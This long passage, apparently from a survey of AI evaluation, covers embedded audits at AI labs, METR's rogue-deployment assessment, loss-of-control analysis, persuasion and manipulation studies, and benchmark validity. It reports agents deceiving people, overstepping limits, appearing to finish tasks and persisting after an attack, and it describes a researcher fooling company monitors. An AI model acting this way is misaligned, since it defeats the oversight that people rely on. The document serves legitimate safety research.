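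An alert is of little use if the person who receives it has no authority to stop the agents, or doesn't know what it means, as happened at OpenAI before the Hugging Face attack.

Outside testers have usually seen only the finished model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such testing could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Testing a finished model also does not show whether a company's monitors cover all its uses of AI. Apollo Research has an interest in wider access because it tests models for covert misbehaviour and sells monitoring software. The incident still supports its argument, since the prototype behind most of the activity was never due for release.

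Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher who now leads an auditing institute, argues that auditors should assess the organisation as a whole. In his view, safety depends on how a company's models, security and decision-making work together, so an auditor who checks one model at a time can miss weaknesses in how these parts interact. Financial auditors similarly examine a company's controls as well as its individual transactions. Models still need their own tests, though, because customers and thieves use them outside the company's controls.

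### Means, motive and opportunity

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) applied this approach to Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw written reasoning. The companies also shared non-public information about the models' capabilities, how staff used and monitored them, and how quickly AI was progressing. METR wrote a private report for each company. Each company then approved the non-public information that could appear in the public report.

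In an assessment covering 16 February to 16 March, METR examined whether internal agents could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that operates on its own and that no human has approved or knows about. It also examined how well such a deployment would survive different levels of security and monitoring. METR sorted the evidence into means, motive and opportunity.

To assess whether agents had the means for a rogue deployment, METR used six benchmarks, four of them its own, and eight open-ended challenges, ranging from hacking METR's infrastructure to working out how to mimic sunlight. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents could complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, as long as progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an opponent, skills they would need to keep a rogue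 deployment going once people started looking for it.

To assess agents' motives, METR gave little weight to propensity benchmarks and staged demonstrations. It relied more on incidents, including some that companies reported privately, and on cheating in its own tests. METR rated each incident on how far the agent knowingly exceeded its instructions and what it did to avoid detection. On hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or overstepped limits to finish the work or appear to have finished it. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power.

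This makes motive the least certain part of the case. An agent that wants to finish a task has a reason to take extra computing power or avoid a monitor for an hour, but less reason to keep a hidden operation running once the task is done. This difference in motive may be smaller than it seems, since many of the agents in the July attack continued for days after they had the answer they needed.

A model's opportunity to misbehave depends on whether the company would notice. The most advanced models needed to reason in words to do hard tasks, so a monitor that read their reasoning was likely to work. METR based this judgment on information about the models' architecture and on their scores on four benchmarks when they could not reason first. The companies also told METR that they had not intentionally trained the reasoning to look legible. This matters because a model trained to produce tidy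 reasoning might learn to hide what it was doing.

Companies' monitors had caught many real cases of harmful behaviour, but they varied in quality. A METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic playing a rogue agent, and disabled or fooled monitors with modest effort. However, the researcher could plan in private, which a model could not. If the monitors had also read the researcher's notes and brainstorming, they would have caught the attempt almost immediately. METR therefore judged that defeating the monitors would be very hard for the models of the time.

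METR concluded that agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them highly robust. The agents could not have hidden a large deployment from an active investigation, or kept it running against a high-priority effort to shut it down. The conclusion that rogue deployments would not be highly robust assumes that the company notices something and decides to act. It also assumes that models have to write down their plans, which evaluators will have to check again for each generation of models. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months, and tentatively planned another assessment for late 2026.

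### What the companies could keep back

METR's agreements did not give the companies a right to approve the public report, which was an improvement on some of its earlier arrangements. But any company could leave without public notice any time before it approved its non-public information for inclusion. If six companies had joined and two had left after seeing poor results, the public report would still have listed only four participants. There is no evidence that this happened, but because it could have, readers can't treat the four as a fair sample of the industry. The option to leave silently also gives a company some leverage while it stays.

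Companies could also redact or anonymise non-public information about themselves. METR noted a redaction only if it considered the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it acknowledges that this judgement was subjective. Apart from exceptions marked in the report, METR judged that nothing important was missing, although companies had removed some interesting supporting details.

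METR also depends on good relations with the companies. It set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions, left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. Avoiding comparisons may have made it easier for companies to take part, but it makes the findings harder to act on. If one company's monitoring is much worse than the others', a regulator needs to know which company.

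### Hazards without a broken part

A company can also lose control of its agents even when every safeguard works as designed. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) defines loss of control inside a developer as a state in which people can no longer reliably limit, audit, reverse or halt AI-made changes in time to prevent serious harm. The paper rejects fault trees and event trees because they trace accidents to failed parts or a clear triggering event, and a gradual loss of control may have neither. A numerical risk model would lack a base rate, since no catastrophic loss of control has happened.

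They instead applied three methods from safety engineering to an imaginary company, which they reconstructed from public documents.

Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA) is a method for finding gaps in a planned system of control. Carlucci and colleagues combined developers' safety frameworks and legal requirements into one description, then checked whether each control had someone responsible for it and a source of feedback. They found about 50 points to resolve. The documents were fairly detailed about monitoring and code review, but much less so about who sets the policies behind them. Four controls had no named owner, including the authority to pause or restrict a model, although the documents did name someone who could expand a model's deployment.

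These are gaps in the public record, and the companies may well have people in these roles. The next stage of STECA compares each requirement with outside evidence, such as whistleblowers' accounts, and marks it as evidenced, violated or unknown.

Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) treats a company as a hierarchy of controllers. Each controller sends instructions to the process below it and receives feedback. Analysts look for ways an instruction could be unsafe, for example because it comes too late. One hazard Carlucci and colleagues identify is that safeguards don't match the model's actual capabilities or autonomy. Reversing this hazard gives the company a rule that safeguards must match or exceed those capabilities at all times.

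The control loop around a coding agent shows how a company could break this rule. The agent changes code, a filter flags suspicious changes, and a reviewer who reads the flags can stop the agent. Carlucci and colleagues question whether a monitoring delay of 30 minutes is short enough, given how fast agents act. The following numbers are invented:

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Changes per hour | 120 | 600 |
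| Changes during a 30-minute delay | 60 | 300 |
| Flags per hour, if the filter flags 5% | 6 | 30 |
| Flags the reviewer can check per hour | 12 | 12 |
| Flags waiting after eight hours | 0 | 144 |

With the new model, a change flagged at the end of the day will wait another 12 hours for review, during which the agent could make 7,200 more changes. The instruction to stop would still work, but it could come far too late. The agent, filter and reviewer all work as intended. The hazard arose because the company replaced the model without expanding its capacity for review.

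The Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) examines how ordinary variations in work can combine into a hazard. The overloaded reviewer might start to skim, or ask for a filter that flags less. Each adjustment could seem sensible and break no rule, yet together they would weaken the safeguard. Carlucci and colleagues conclude that such routine variation can gradually make safeguards less suited to the risk and less independent of one another.

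None of the three methods estimates how likely a hazard is, and different analysts would probably draw the company's structure differently. The methods are mainly useful here for identifying what outsiders would need to know. For example, someone with access to the company could find out who has the authority to pause a model and whether that person has ever paused one.

### Letting evaluators in

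Embedded assessment gives outside evaluators this kind of access. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a September 2026 paper from a research centre on AI policy, examines seven design questions, which come down to roughly the following:

1. **Scope:** what will the evaluators assess?
2. **Information gathering:** which systems, documents and staff can they consult?
3. **Duration:** how long will they stay?
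4. **Timing:** at what stage of development will they start?
5. **Terms of engagement:** who chooses and pays them, and what rules bind them?
6. **Disclosure:** what can they publish, and who can remove material?
7. **Escalation:** where can they take a dispute or an urgent concern?

GovAI recommends continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. They should cover at least the monitoring of internal agents, the agents' permissions and security controls, and model alignment.

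One way to settle the scope is to start from claims that the company would need to be true. Under a pilot agreement with OpenAI, a team from Apollo Research will investigate whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' alignment or controls. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the four claims it will test:

- Training did not encourage subversion.
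- Strong evaluations and attempts to provoke subversion do not bring it out.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

The claims depend on one another. A clean record during internal use is convincing only if the claim about detection is also true. If models had made ten independent attempts at subversion, monitors that catch 5% of such attempts would have had a 60% chance of missing all ten. For monitors that catch half, the chance would have been 0.1%. The design also makes gaps visible, because Apollo Research has to state which questions it could not assess.

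The claim about training requires evidence that tests of the finished model can't provide. Apollo Research proposes "training-run assessments", in which outsiders examine intermediate versions of a model, the rewards it received, and how the developer responded to warning signs. METR plans to do something similar at OpenAI by looking for misaligned behaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed.

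### Two companies' terms

In September 2026 the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI promised outside evaluators access close to that of employees. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started work. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements on 16 November with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce (a non-profit that studies model behaviour) and Goodfire (a company that analyses models' internal workings).

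| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Six staff with employee-like access, company equipment and internal tools | Six staff for four months, with selected models, training data and monitoring systems | Six weeks with a handful of models and selected alignment tests |
| Company veto | None | None over unfavourable findings as such | None; Transluce has editorial control |
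| Redactions | Anthropic can require them for some sensitive information | OpenAI can request them for confidential information, including evidence | OpenAI can request them for non-public information |
| Other limits on publication | METR can disclose redactions and whether findings depended on them | Information from staff needs OpenAI's confirmation or independent evidence | No results about models used only inside OpenAI |

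*Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) and *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) describe Anthropic's terms. Boero reports that the company has no veto over publication. These terms do not apply to everyone who evaluates Anthropic. *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic keeps a right to review and sign off on reports by evaluators it has not worked with before.

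OpenAI keeps considerable control over Transluce's embedded assessment. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI approves the staff who take part and decides on any request for further access. But Transluce accepts no payment, can publish which requests OpenAI refused, and can take disputes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's.

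Goodfire's role is closer to consulting, because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The refusal is some evidence of independence, but an evaluator that a developer might buy has a possible conflict of interest that a non-profit doesn't.

### The dispute over limits

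NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think OpenAI's terms fall far short of its promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objected that the assessments were narrow, that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee who is not on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo Research's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, which could discourage the employees with the most worrying information from coming forward.

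OpenAI told NPR that embedded evaluations have no standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Evaluators can ask to speak to people not on the list.

There are good reasons for some limits. Anthropic points out that some safety information would help malicious actors, and some of it is commercially sensitive. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that both companies feared evaluators might take secrets to rivals. They discussed having staff watch the evaluators work and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once. A company that expects leaks will probably offer less access, so evaluators may have to accept some restrictions on publication in order to see more.

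Assessing AI use inside these companies is difficult because the same fact can be both a trade secret and evidence of risk. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR could still share its main conclusions about risk and list the important evidence it could and could not discuss. But it acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's judgement on a question that experts with the same evidence might answer differently.

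Inside access still gave the public information it would not otherwise have had. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic said publicly in August that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". METR read a private version that was worded less certainly, and calculated from it that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

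Restrictions on access seem more damaging than redactions. An evaluator who has seen everything can at least warn that the published evidence is incomplete or the company's summary misleading, while one who has seen only selected material may not know what is missing. OpenAI lets evaluators disclose refused requests, but they can only request what they know or suspect exists, and talking to staff is one of the main ways to find out what does.

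The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is harder to justify, because internal use is one of the main reasons for embedding evaluators. OpenAI will give the board's safety committee Transluce's complete findings, so someone with authority over the company could act on a serious problem. But the public would not learn of it from Transluce's report, and neither would other developers whose internal models might have the same fault. OpenAI could protect its secrets with a narrower rule that let Transluce describe the problem without the model's technical details.

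## Measuring effects on society

Researchers have to study a model's users to learn what happens when a hundred million people use it, because they cannot observe this from inside the developer's offices. The hard part is estimating how those people would have fared without the AI.

### Experiments on persuasion

Political persuasion is unusually easy to test because an experiment takes each participant only minutes. Researchers ask people how strongly they agree with a statement, on a scale from 0 to 100. They then randomly assign each person either to talk with a chatbot that argues for the statement or to a control group that has no such conversation, and ask everyone again. The persuasive effect is the difference between the two groups' average final answers, in percentage points.

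Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three very large experiments of this kind, which *Science* published in December 2025. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute and several universities, tested 19 language models on 76,977 UK adults and 707 political issues. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and the average condition moved people by 9.4 points. Some changes to the AI mattered much more than others:

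| Change | Added persuasion, in points |
|---|---|
| Giving the model personal information about the participant | 0.4 |
| Using ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| Telling the model to argue with facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Newer post-training for GPT-4o | 3.5 |
| Holding a conversation instead of showing one written message (GPT-4.5) | 3.6 |

Post-training, the later stage of training that shapes how a model responds, made more difference than model size or personal tailoring, the two things people tend to worry about. Small groups can also do it. The team trained a second model to predict which replies would change minds, and used it to choose among a small open-weight model's draft replies. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to 9, level with a 2024 version of GPT-4o.

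The more persuasive systems were usually less accurate. The team used a language model with web search to check 466,769 claims, after comparing a sample of its ratings with those of professional fact-checkers. The model rated 81% of the claims as accurate. When the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to rely on facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions had an estimated effect of 15.9 points. Its conversations contained about 22 checkable claims each, of which 30%, or roughly seven, were inaccurate. Conversations in the average condition contained between five and six, of which 16%, or roughly one, were inaccurate.

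The falsehoods themselves don't seem to have persuaded people. When the team told one model to make up information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. The number of claims mattered more, and models that made many claims also made more mistakes.

A later study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), supports this explanation. It compared AI systems with several kinds of human persuader, including elite debaters, four of whom were world champions. The AI beat the debaters by 4.6 points. When the researchers limited it to human message length and typing speed, it only tied with debaters who had since been coached. Participants were also poor at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no relation to whether participants felt the persuader had made things up.

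The main weakness of these experiments is that they mostly measure opinions right after a paid conversation. In the debaters study, the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, and the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. People's actions may also not follow from the opinions they report. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), talking to a chatbot made people 19.7 points more likely to sign a real petition. But of the eight strategies tested, arguing with facts about the issue was the most effective at changing opinions and the least effective at getting people to sign.

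If that is right, a developer who ranks models by how far they shift opinions could get the wrong ranking for how far they change behaviour. But the evidence for no link is weaker than it looks, because the two comparisons use only 15 and eight conditions. With 15, a measured correlation of 0.05 is compatible with a true one anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5.

### From persuasion to manipulation

Changing someone's mind with good evidence is not a harm, so a regulator cannot judge from a persuasion score alone whether to worry. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), by a team mostly from Google DeepMind, tries to isolate harmful influence. It defines manipulation as influence that deliberately gets around a person's ability to reason, for example by inventing a deadline.

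The researchers recruited 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India for tasks about public policy, investments or food supplements. One group talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which was instructed to use manipulative tactics. Another talked to the same model when it had a hidden goal but no instruction to manipulate, and a control group read cards that argued for one side. Participants could then act on their opinions, for example by giving up part of their bonus. The funds, supplements and charities were fictitious because causing real losses would be unethical, and the researchers explained this to participants afterwards.

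In the policy task, the model used at least one of eight manipulative tactics in 30.3% of its replies when told to, and in 8.8% when given only the hidden goal. But the extra tactics often made no significant difference to what people believed or did. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with smaller changes in belief. This is only a correlation, so the tactics may not have backfired; a model might use fear mostly on people who are already resisting it.

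Results also varied by subject and country. The model was most effective on investments and least effective on health, where one version did worse than the cards at strengthening people's existing views. Participants in India differed from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. Results from testing only Americans on politics would therefore have been a poor guide to the model's effect on Indians choosing a supplement.

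Akbulut and colleagues can count manipulative tactics and people who changed their minds, but they cannot tell how many of those people did so because of manipulation. Most of the model's replies contained none of the eight tactics, and ordinary arguments may account for much of the effect.

### Trials with ordinary users

Emotional reliance on a chatbot builds up over weeks, so a nine-minute experiment would miss it. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a four-week trial run by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. The researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day and randomly assigned them to nine groups. Each group combined one way of chatting (text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice) with one kind of topic (personal, impersonal or freely chosen). Questionnaires measured loneliness,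 time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and compulsive use.

On average, participants ended the month slightly less lonely but socialised slightly less. Those who used the chatbot for longer each day were lonelier, socialised less and depended more on the chatbot.

The trial cannot show that heavy use makes people lonely, because the researchers assigned the voice and the topic, not the amount of use. Someone whose relationship ended in the second week might feel lonelier and also talk to ChatGPT more. The team adjusted for loneliness at the start, but that does not rule out this possibility. The trial also cannot show that ChatGPT caused the average changes, because every group used it. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that holidays or the season might explain them.

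The trial is better evidence about design. For the same amount of daily use, people with either voice were less dependent on the chatbot than people who typed, though this advantage faded among heavy users. But voice also led people to talk for longer, so comparing people with equal use leaves out part of its effect.

A smaller trial included the missing control group. According to a summary in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), researchers had 183 people either chat with an AI companion or play word games every day for three weeks. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships, and the word games were more habit-forming. A trial of that size could easily miss a small effect or a rare but serious one.

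Researchers can also randomise the suspected cause. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) describes a month-long experiment that varied how strongly a chatbot sought a relationship with its user. Users grew more attached to relationship-seeking chatbots, and attachment peaked when the behaviour was moderately strong. Users' distress at the thought of losing the chatbot grew in every condition, but faster with relationship-seeking chatbots. Because the experimenters set the strength of this behaviour, the comparison does not depend on which users prefer such chatbots.

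Longer studies lose participants. In *Living with AI Companions* (2026), 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, answered a first survey, and 439 answered again about a year later. If, for example, 20% of those who came back had felt worse, the share among everyone who started could be anywhere from 7%, if none of the dropouts felt worse, to 70%, if all of them did. The researchers applied a statistical correction for dropout, which narrows this range only if its assumptions about who drops out are right.

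### ARIA's three levels

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tried to combine laboratory tests with studies of ordinary use in one programme, Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA). Its *ARIA Pilot Evaluation Plan* (2024) sets out three levels of evaluation. Model testing checks whether an application can do what its makers claim, red teaming stress-tests it, and field testing examines how people engage with it in regular use.

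For the shop's chatbot, model testers would check whether it states the refund policy correctly. Red teamers would try to make it pay a fraudster. Field testers would let ordinary customers bring their own complaints, and would record the chatbot's answers and whether they helped. Each level can correct the others. Red teaming may expose failures that customers would never trigger, and field testing may show that customers misread a correct answer, which an attacker would not examine.

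In *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, Amironesei, Godil and colleagues describe a modest pilot in which NIST tested seven applications from five organisations in three scenarios, called TV Spoilers, Meal Planner and Pathfinder. Assessors labelled the conversations and the testers filled in questionnaires. NIST (2025) then combined these judgements in "measurement trees", in which many small ratings feed into a few broad ones. The trees are open to inspection. Users can also customise them, so two agencies could give the same application different overall scores by weighting the branches differently.

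Field testing of this kind captures misunderstandings that a benchmark cannot. Its main weakness is that participants may behave differently from people with a real problem, and one session about meal plans cannot show how a year of use affects someone's diet. It also records only individual experiences, so it misses effects that arise when many people use the same system. For example, if a million customers received the same meal plan and the price of lentils doubled as a result, testers' questionnaires would not reveal it.

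### Analysing real conversations

Developers already have records of how people use their products. To study these records without reading private messages, they have a language model sort the conversations into categories and keep only the labels or totals. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to more than three million conversations as a companion to the four-week trial. One set of classifiers checked for broad themes such as loneliness, and if a theme was present, narrower classifiers checked for particular signs, such as a chatbot calling its user "honey". A small group of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional conversations.

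Anthropic's *Who's in Charge?* (2026) analyses 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025 for signs that the chatbot might weaken people's control over their own beliefs and choices. About one conversation in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable. Roughly one in 1,300 had severe potential to distort the user's picture of reality, which the paper estimates would come to about 76,000 conversations a day for a chatbot with 100 million daily conversations. Software development made up about 40% of use and carried very little of the risk.

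Even a rate of one in 1,300 would mean more than 1,100 conversations in the sample, so chance is not a serious problem for these rates, but misclassification could be. If the classifier wrongly flagged just one ordinary conversation in 2,000, those mistakes would account for about 65% of the conversations flagged for distorting reality. Long conversations make this worse if the classifier judges each message separately. With a 1% chance of a false alarm per message, a conversation of 50 messages has about a 40% chance of at least one. Phang and colleagues acknowledge this bias in one version of their method. Privacy protection also makes errors harder to find, because the simplest check would be for people to read the flagged conversations.

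Even a perfect classifier would have only the transcript to work from. Suppose a user asks whether a colleague is plotting against him and the chatbot agrees that the signs are there. The transcript may not show whether he confronts the colleague the next morning or shows the answer to his sister, who talks him out of it. It also may not show whether he is writing a novel, or whether the colleague really is plotting. *Who's in Charge?* separates the potential for disempowerment from cases where it seems to have actually happened, and finds lower rates for the latter. But the evidence for both comes from conversations, so harm that appears only after the conversation ends isn't counted.

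A count of conversations also doesn't show how many people are having them. If a few people have most of the troubling conversations, 76,000 a day could mean a small group in a serious state rather than 76,000 new people each day. Following consenting users over time, with occasional surveys, would distinguish the two.

Usage records also mix the effects of a product with the reasons people chose it. On ChatGPT, most signs of emotional use appeared 3 to 10 times as often in voice conversations as in text. In the trial, which assigned people to voice or text at random, text conversations were more emotional. The two analyses counted somewhat differently, but the most likely explanation is that people use text for a lot of routine work and choose voice when they feel like talking, which someone with only the usage records could easily have mistaken for an effect of voice.

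### Simulated populations

Some effects appear only when many agents interact. In July's attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents influenced one another in ways that tests of each agent alone would have missed. Similar effects could occur in a market where AI agents buy and sell for people.

Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) simulates a market in which AI agents represent customers and businesses. The customers' agents search for a business, ask questions, sometimes negotiate, and then pay. The customers and businesses are invented, so researchers know what each customer wants and can calculate how much better or worse off the market leaves everyone. They can also change one thing at a time, such as the model behind the agents, or introduce a business that tries to manipulate the agents. The software is public, so other teams can test different market rules.

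An invented example shows what such a simulation can add. Ten restaurants can each serve 20 customers, and 100 people want dinner. If people choose for themselves, most restaurants get about ten customers because tastes differ. If all 100 instead use shopping agents built on the same model, every agent picks the restaurant with the best reviews. Eighty people then go without a table while nine restaurants stand empty, although a test of one agent would have found nothing wrong with its choice.

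A simulated population behaves the way its builders and models make it behave, which may differ from how real people behave. Real customers, for example, would complain, and some would switch their agent off. When Akbulut and colleagues replaced their human participants with simulated ones, the model under test used manipulative tactics more often, probably because the simulated people responded differently. Simulations should be more trustworthy where the real participants are also AI agents, as in automated trading between firms, than where models stand in for voters or patients. In either case, simulations can help discover that something could go wrong, but they give poor estimates of how often it will.

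### Why individual effects don't add up

Suppose a chatbot moves the people who talk to it 10 points towards a policy, in a country with 50 million voters. A campaign would learn almost nothing by multiplying the two numbers, because most voters will never have the conversation.

Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, measured how hard it is to get people to talk to a political chatbot. In their experiments, chatbots were about as persuasive as campaign videos. They then bought advertisements on Meta's platforms offering people $1 to talk to a political chatbot. Of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement, 73 or fewer (under 1%) wrote at least two messages. Chen and colleagues estimate that even if the campaign reached 130 million Americans, it would gain only about 57,000 votes.

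A rough formula for the effect on a whole population is

**average shift = share of people reached × lasting effect on each**

In the debaters study, a shift of 1.9 points remained months after a conversation. Reaching 0.9% of voters with that effect would move average opinion by less than 0.02 points. But if half the electorate already used a chatbot that argued for one side just as effectively, the shift would be nearly a full point, enough to matter in a close election. An everyday assistant would probably argue less forcefully than one built to persuade, but it would have many chances to influence each user. This is a reason to watch the politics of widely used assistants at least as closely as campaign bots.

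Cost estimates are just as sensitive to assumptions about the world outside the experiment. Chen and colleagues put the cost of winning a voter at $48 to $74 with a chatbot and $100 with video advertisements. They assumed that all of the chatbot's effect in the experiment would carry over to real life, but only 1% of the videos' effect, which was the lowest estimate from the 12 experts they asked. With the experts' median estimate of 14%, the videos would cost about $7 per voter, far less than the chatbot.

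If one party uses persuasive chatbots, its rivals can do the same, and much of the effect may cancel out. But Hackenburg and colleagues point out in their study of expert persuaders that influence could still pass to the companies that decide which positions their models will argue for, so the old balance would not return. An experiment with one chatbot and one voter would not detect this shift.

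Effects on jobs are especially hard to predict because people adapt. Suppose a trial finds that AI lets translators do 25% more work in a day. If lower prices then lead customers to order 25% more translation, employment stays the same. If they order only 10% more, the industry needs 12% fewer translators (1.10 ÷ 1.25 = 0.88). The trial's measurement is correct in both cases, but employment also depends on customers, who weren't part of the trial. Trust also depends on how people adapt. A person who learns that a chatbot lied may become more careful, which is healthy, or may stop believing accurate reports too.

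Finally, researchers are running out of non-users to compare with AI users. Once most pupils in a school use AI, the few who don't are probably unusual in other ways, so they make a poor control group.

Random assignment within a classroom doesn't fully solve this, because pupils share tools and teachers change their lessons for everyone. Researchers can assign whole schools instead, but pupils in the same school resemble each other, so each adds less information. If *n* pupils come from schools that each supply *m* of them, and ρ is the share of the variation in results that lies between schools, then the trial is only as informative as one with

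**n ÷ [1 + (m − 1)ρ]**

independent pupils. For 4,000 pupils in 40 schools and a ρ of 0.1, that is about 370. Measuring effects on whole communities therefore takes far more people than measuring effects on individuals, and for a national election or labour market there is only one community to observe.

### What developers can learn before release

Some researchers conclude that nobody can test for societal risks in advance. Gandhi and colleagues argue that evaluations before release have limited power to predict risk, since harm also depends on how many people use a system and on the society around it. Neither is known on release day, and the release changes both. A developer who reports that a model passed a "societal impact test" would be claiming to know how schools, employers and rival campaigns will react to it.

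Developers have good reason to test early even if they can't forecast a model's effects on society. The newer version of GPT-4o in the *Science* study was 3.5 points more persuasive than the older one, and its share of accurate claims was more than 12 points lower. A developer could have found this before release and would have had good reason to fix it, whatever the effect on any election. Comparing two versions of a model is much easier than predicting either one's effect on a country, and the comparison is often enough to choose between them.

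Some early indicators have already failed, however. Akbulut and colleagues compared counts of manipulative tactics with what people did, and found that the counts did not reliably predict manipulation. Chen and colleagues criticise OpenAI for assessing its o1 model mainly by asking raters whether messages seem persuasive, because such ratings rarely match how many minds a message changes. An indicator deserves weight only after someone has checked it against the outcome it is supposed to predict. For most societal harms, that check has to wait until people are using the system.

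The sceptics therefore seem right about the size of societal effects, but it does not seem to follow that developers should wait. Developers can use tests before release to find a plausible route to harm, such as growing distress at losing a companion, and plan how to monitor it. They could offer a new feature to randomly chosen regions a few months before the rest, which would create the control group that many studies lack. Public agencies can regularly measure loneliness, reading skills or trust in news, whether or not a developer cooperates. These surveys are most valuable when they begin before a product spreads, because agencies cannot collect a baseline afterwards.

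## How much a test result can show

Akbulut and colleagues' counts of manipulative tactics did not reliably predict manipulation, and any test can fail in the same way. Construct validity is how well a test measures what its makers intend. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that students sit without calculators. Its questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model that makes mistakes with large numbers could still do very well. Anyone who took the score as a measure of general mathematical ability would overestimate that model.

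External validity is the degree to which a result holds outside the test. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) estimated how likely models were to give a harmful answer to particular requests. Rewording a request, without trying to trick the model, could change that probability by a factor of 100 or more. A result that is accurate for the tested wording can therefore be a poor guide to how the model will respond when users word the request differently.

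Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. About 78% of the benchmarks defined what they set out to measure, but almost half of those definitions were contested. Only 53% of the benchmarks offered any evidence of construct validity, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. These percentages are rough, because agreement between experts who reviewed the same paper was only about halfway between chance and perfect. The review also stops at 2024, before most tests of agents.

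Evaluators can check construct validity with data. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes two criteria from the social sciences. Tests of the same ability should agree with one another (convergent validity) and agree less with tests of other abilities (discriminant validity). A hacking test probably measures general ability if models' ranks on it match their ranks on a general-knowledge quiz more closely than their ranks on other hacking tests.

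### What a few runs can show

Even a valid test's result depends partly on chance, especially when runs are expensive and therefore few. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that would include the true rate in at least 95% of repeated tests. The table gives these intervals for four results from the cyber ranges.

| Result | Success rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy, 12 of 12 | 100% | 74% to 100% |
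| Later Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, 6 of 10 | 60% | 26% to 88% |
| First Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, 3 of 10 | 30% | 7% to 65% |
| GPT-5.5 on The Last Ones (first report), 2 of 10 | 20% | 3% to 56% |

These limits come from the exact, or Clopper-Pearson, method. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to harmful answers. The lower limit is the true rate at which a result this high or higher would have only a 2.5% chance, and the upper limit is the true rate at which a result this low or lower would have only that chance. For 12 successes in 12 runs, the lower limit L satisfies L¹² = 0.025, so L is about 74%.

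The two versions of Mythos Preview succeeded in 60% and 30% of attempts. If both had a true success rate near 45%, chance would produce a gap at least this large about a quarter of the time. The later version's success on a second range is better evidence that it had improved.

Many evaluators use a simpler formula:

**p ± 1.96 × √[p(1 − p)/n]**

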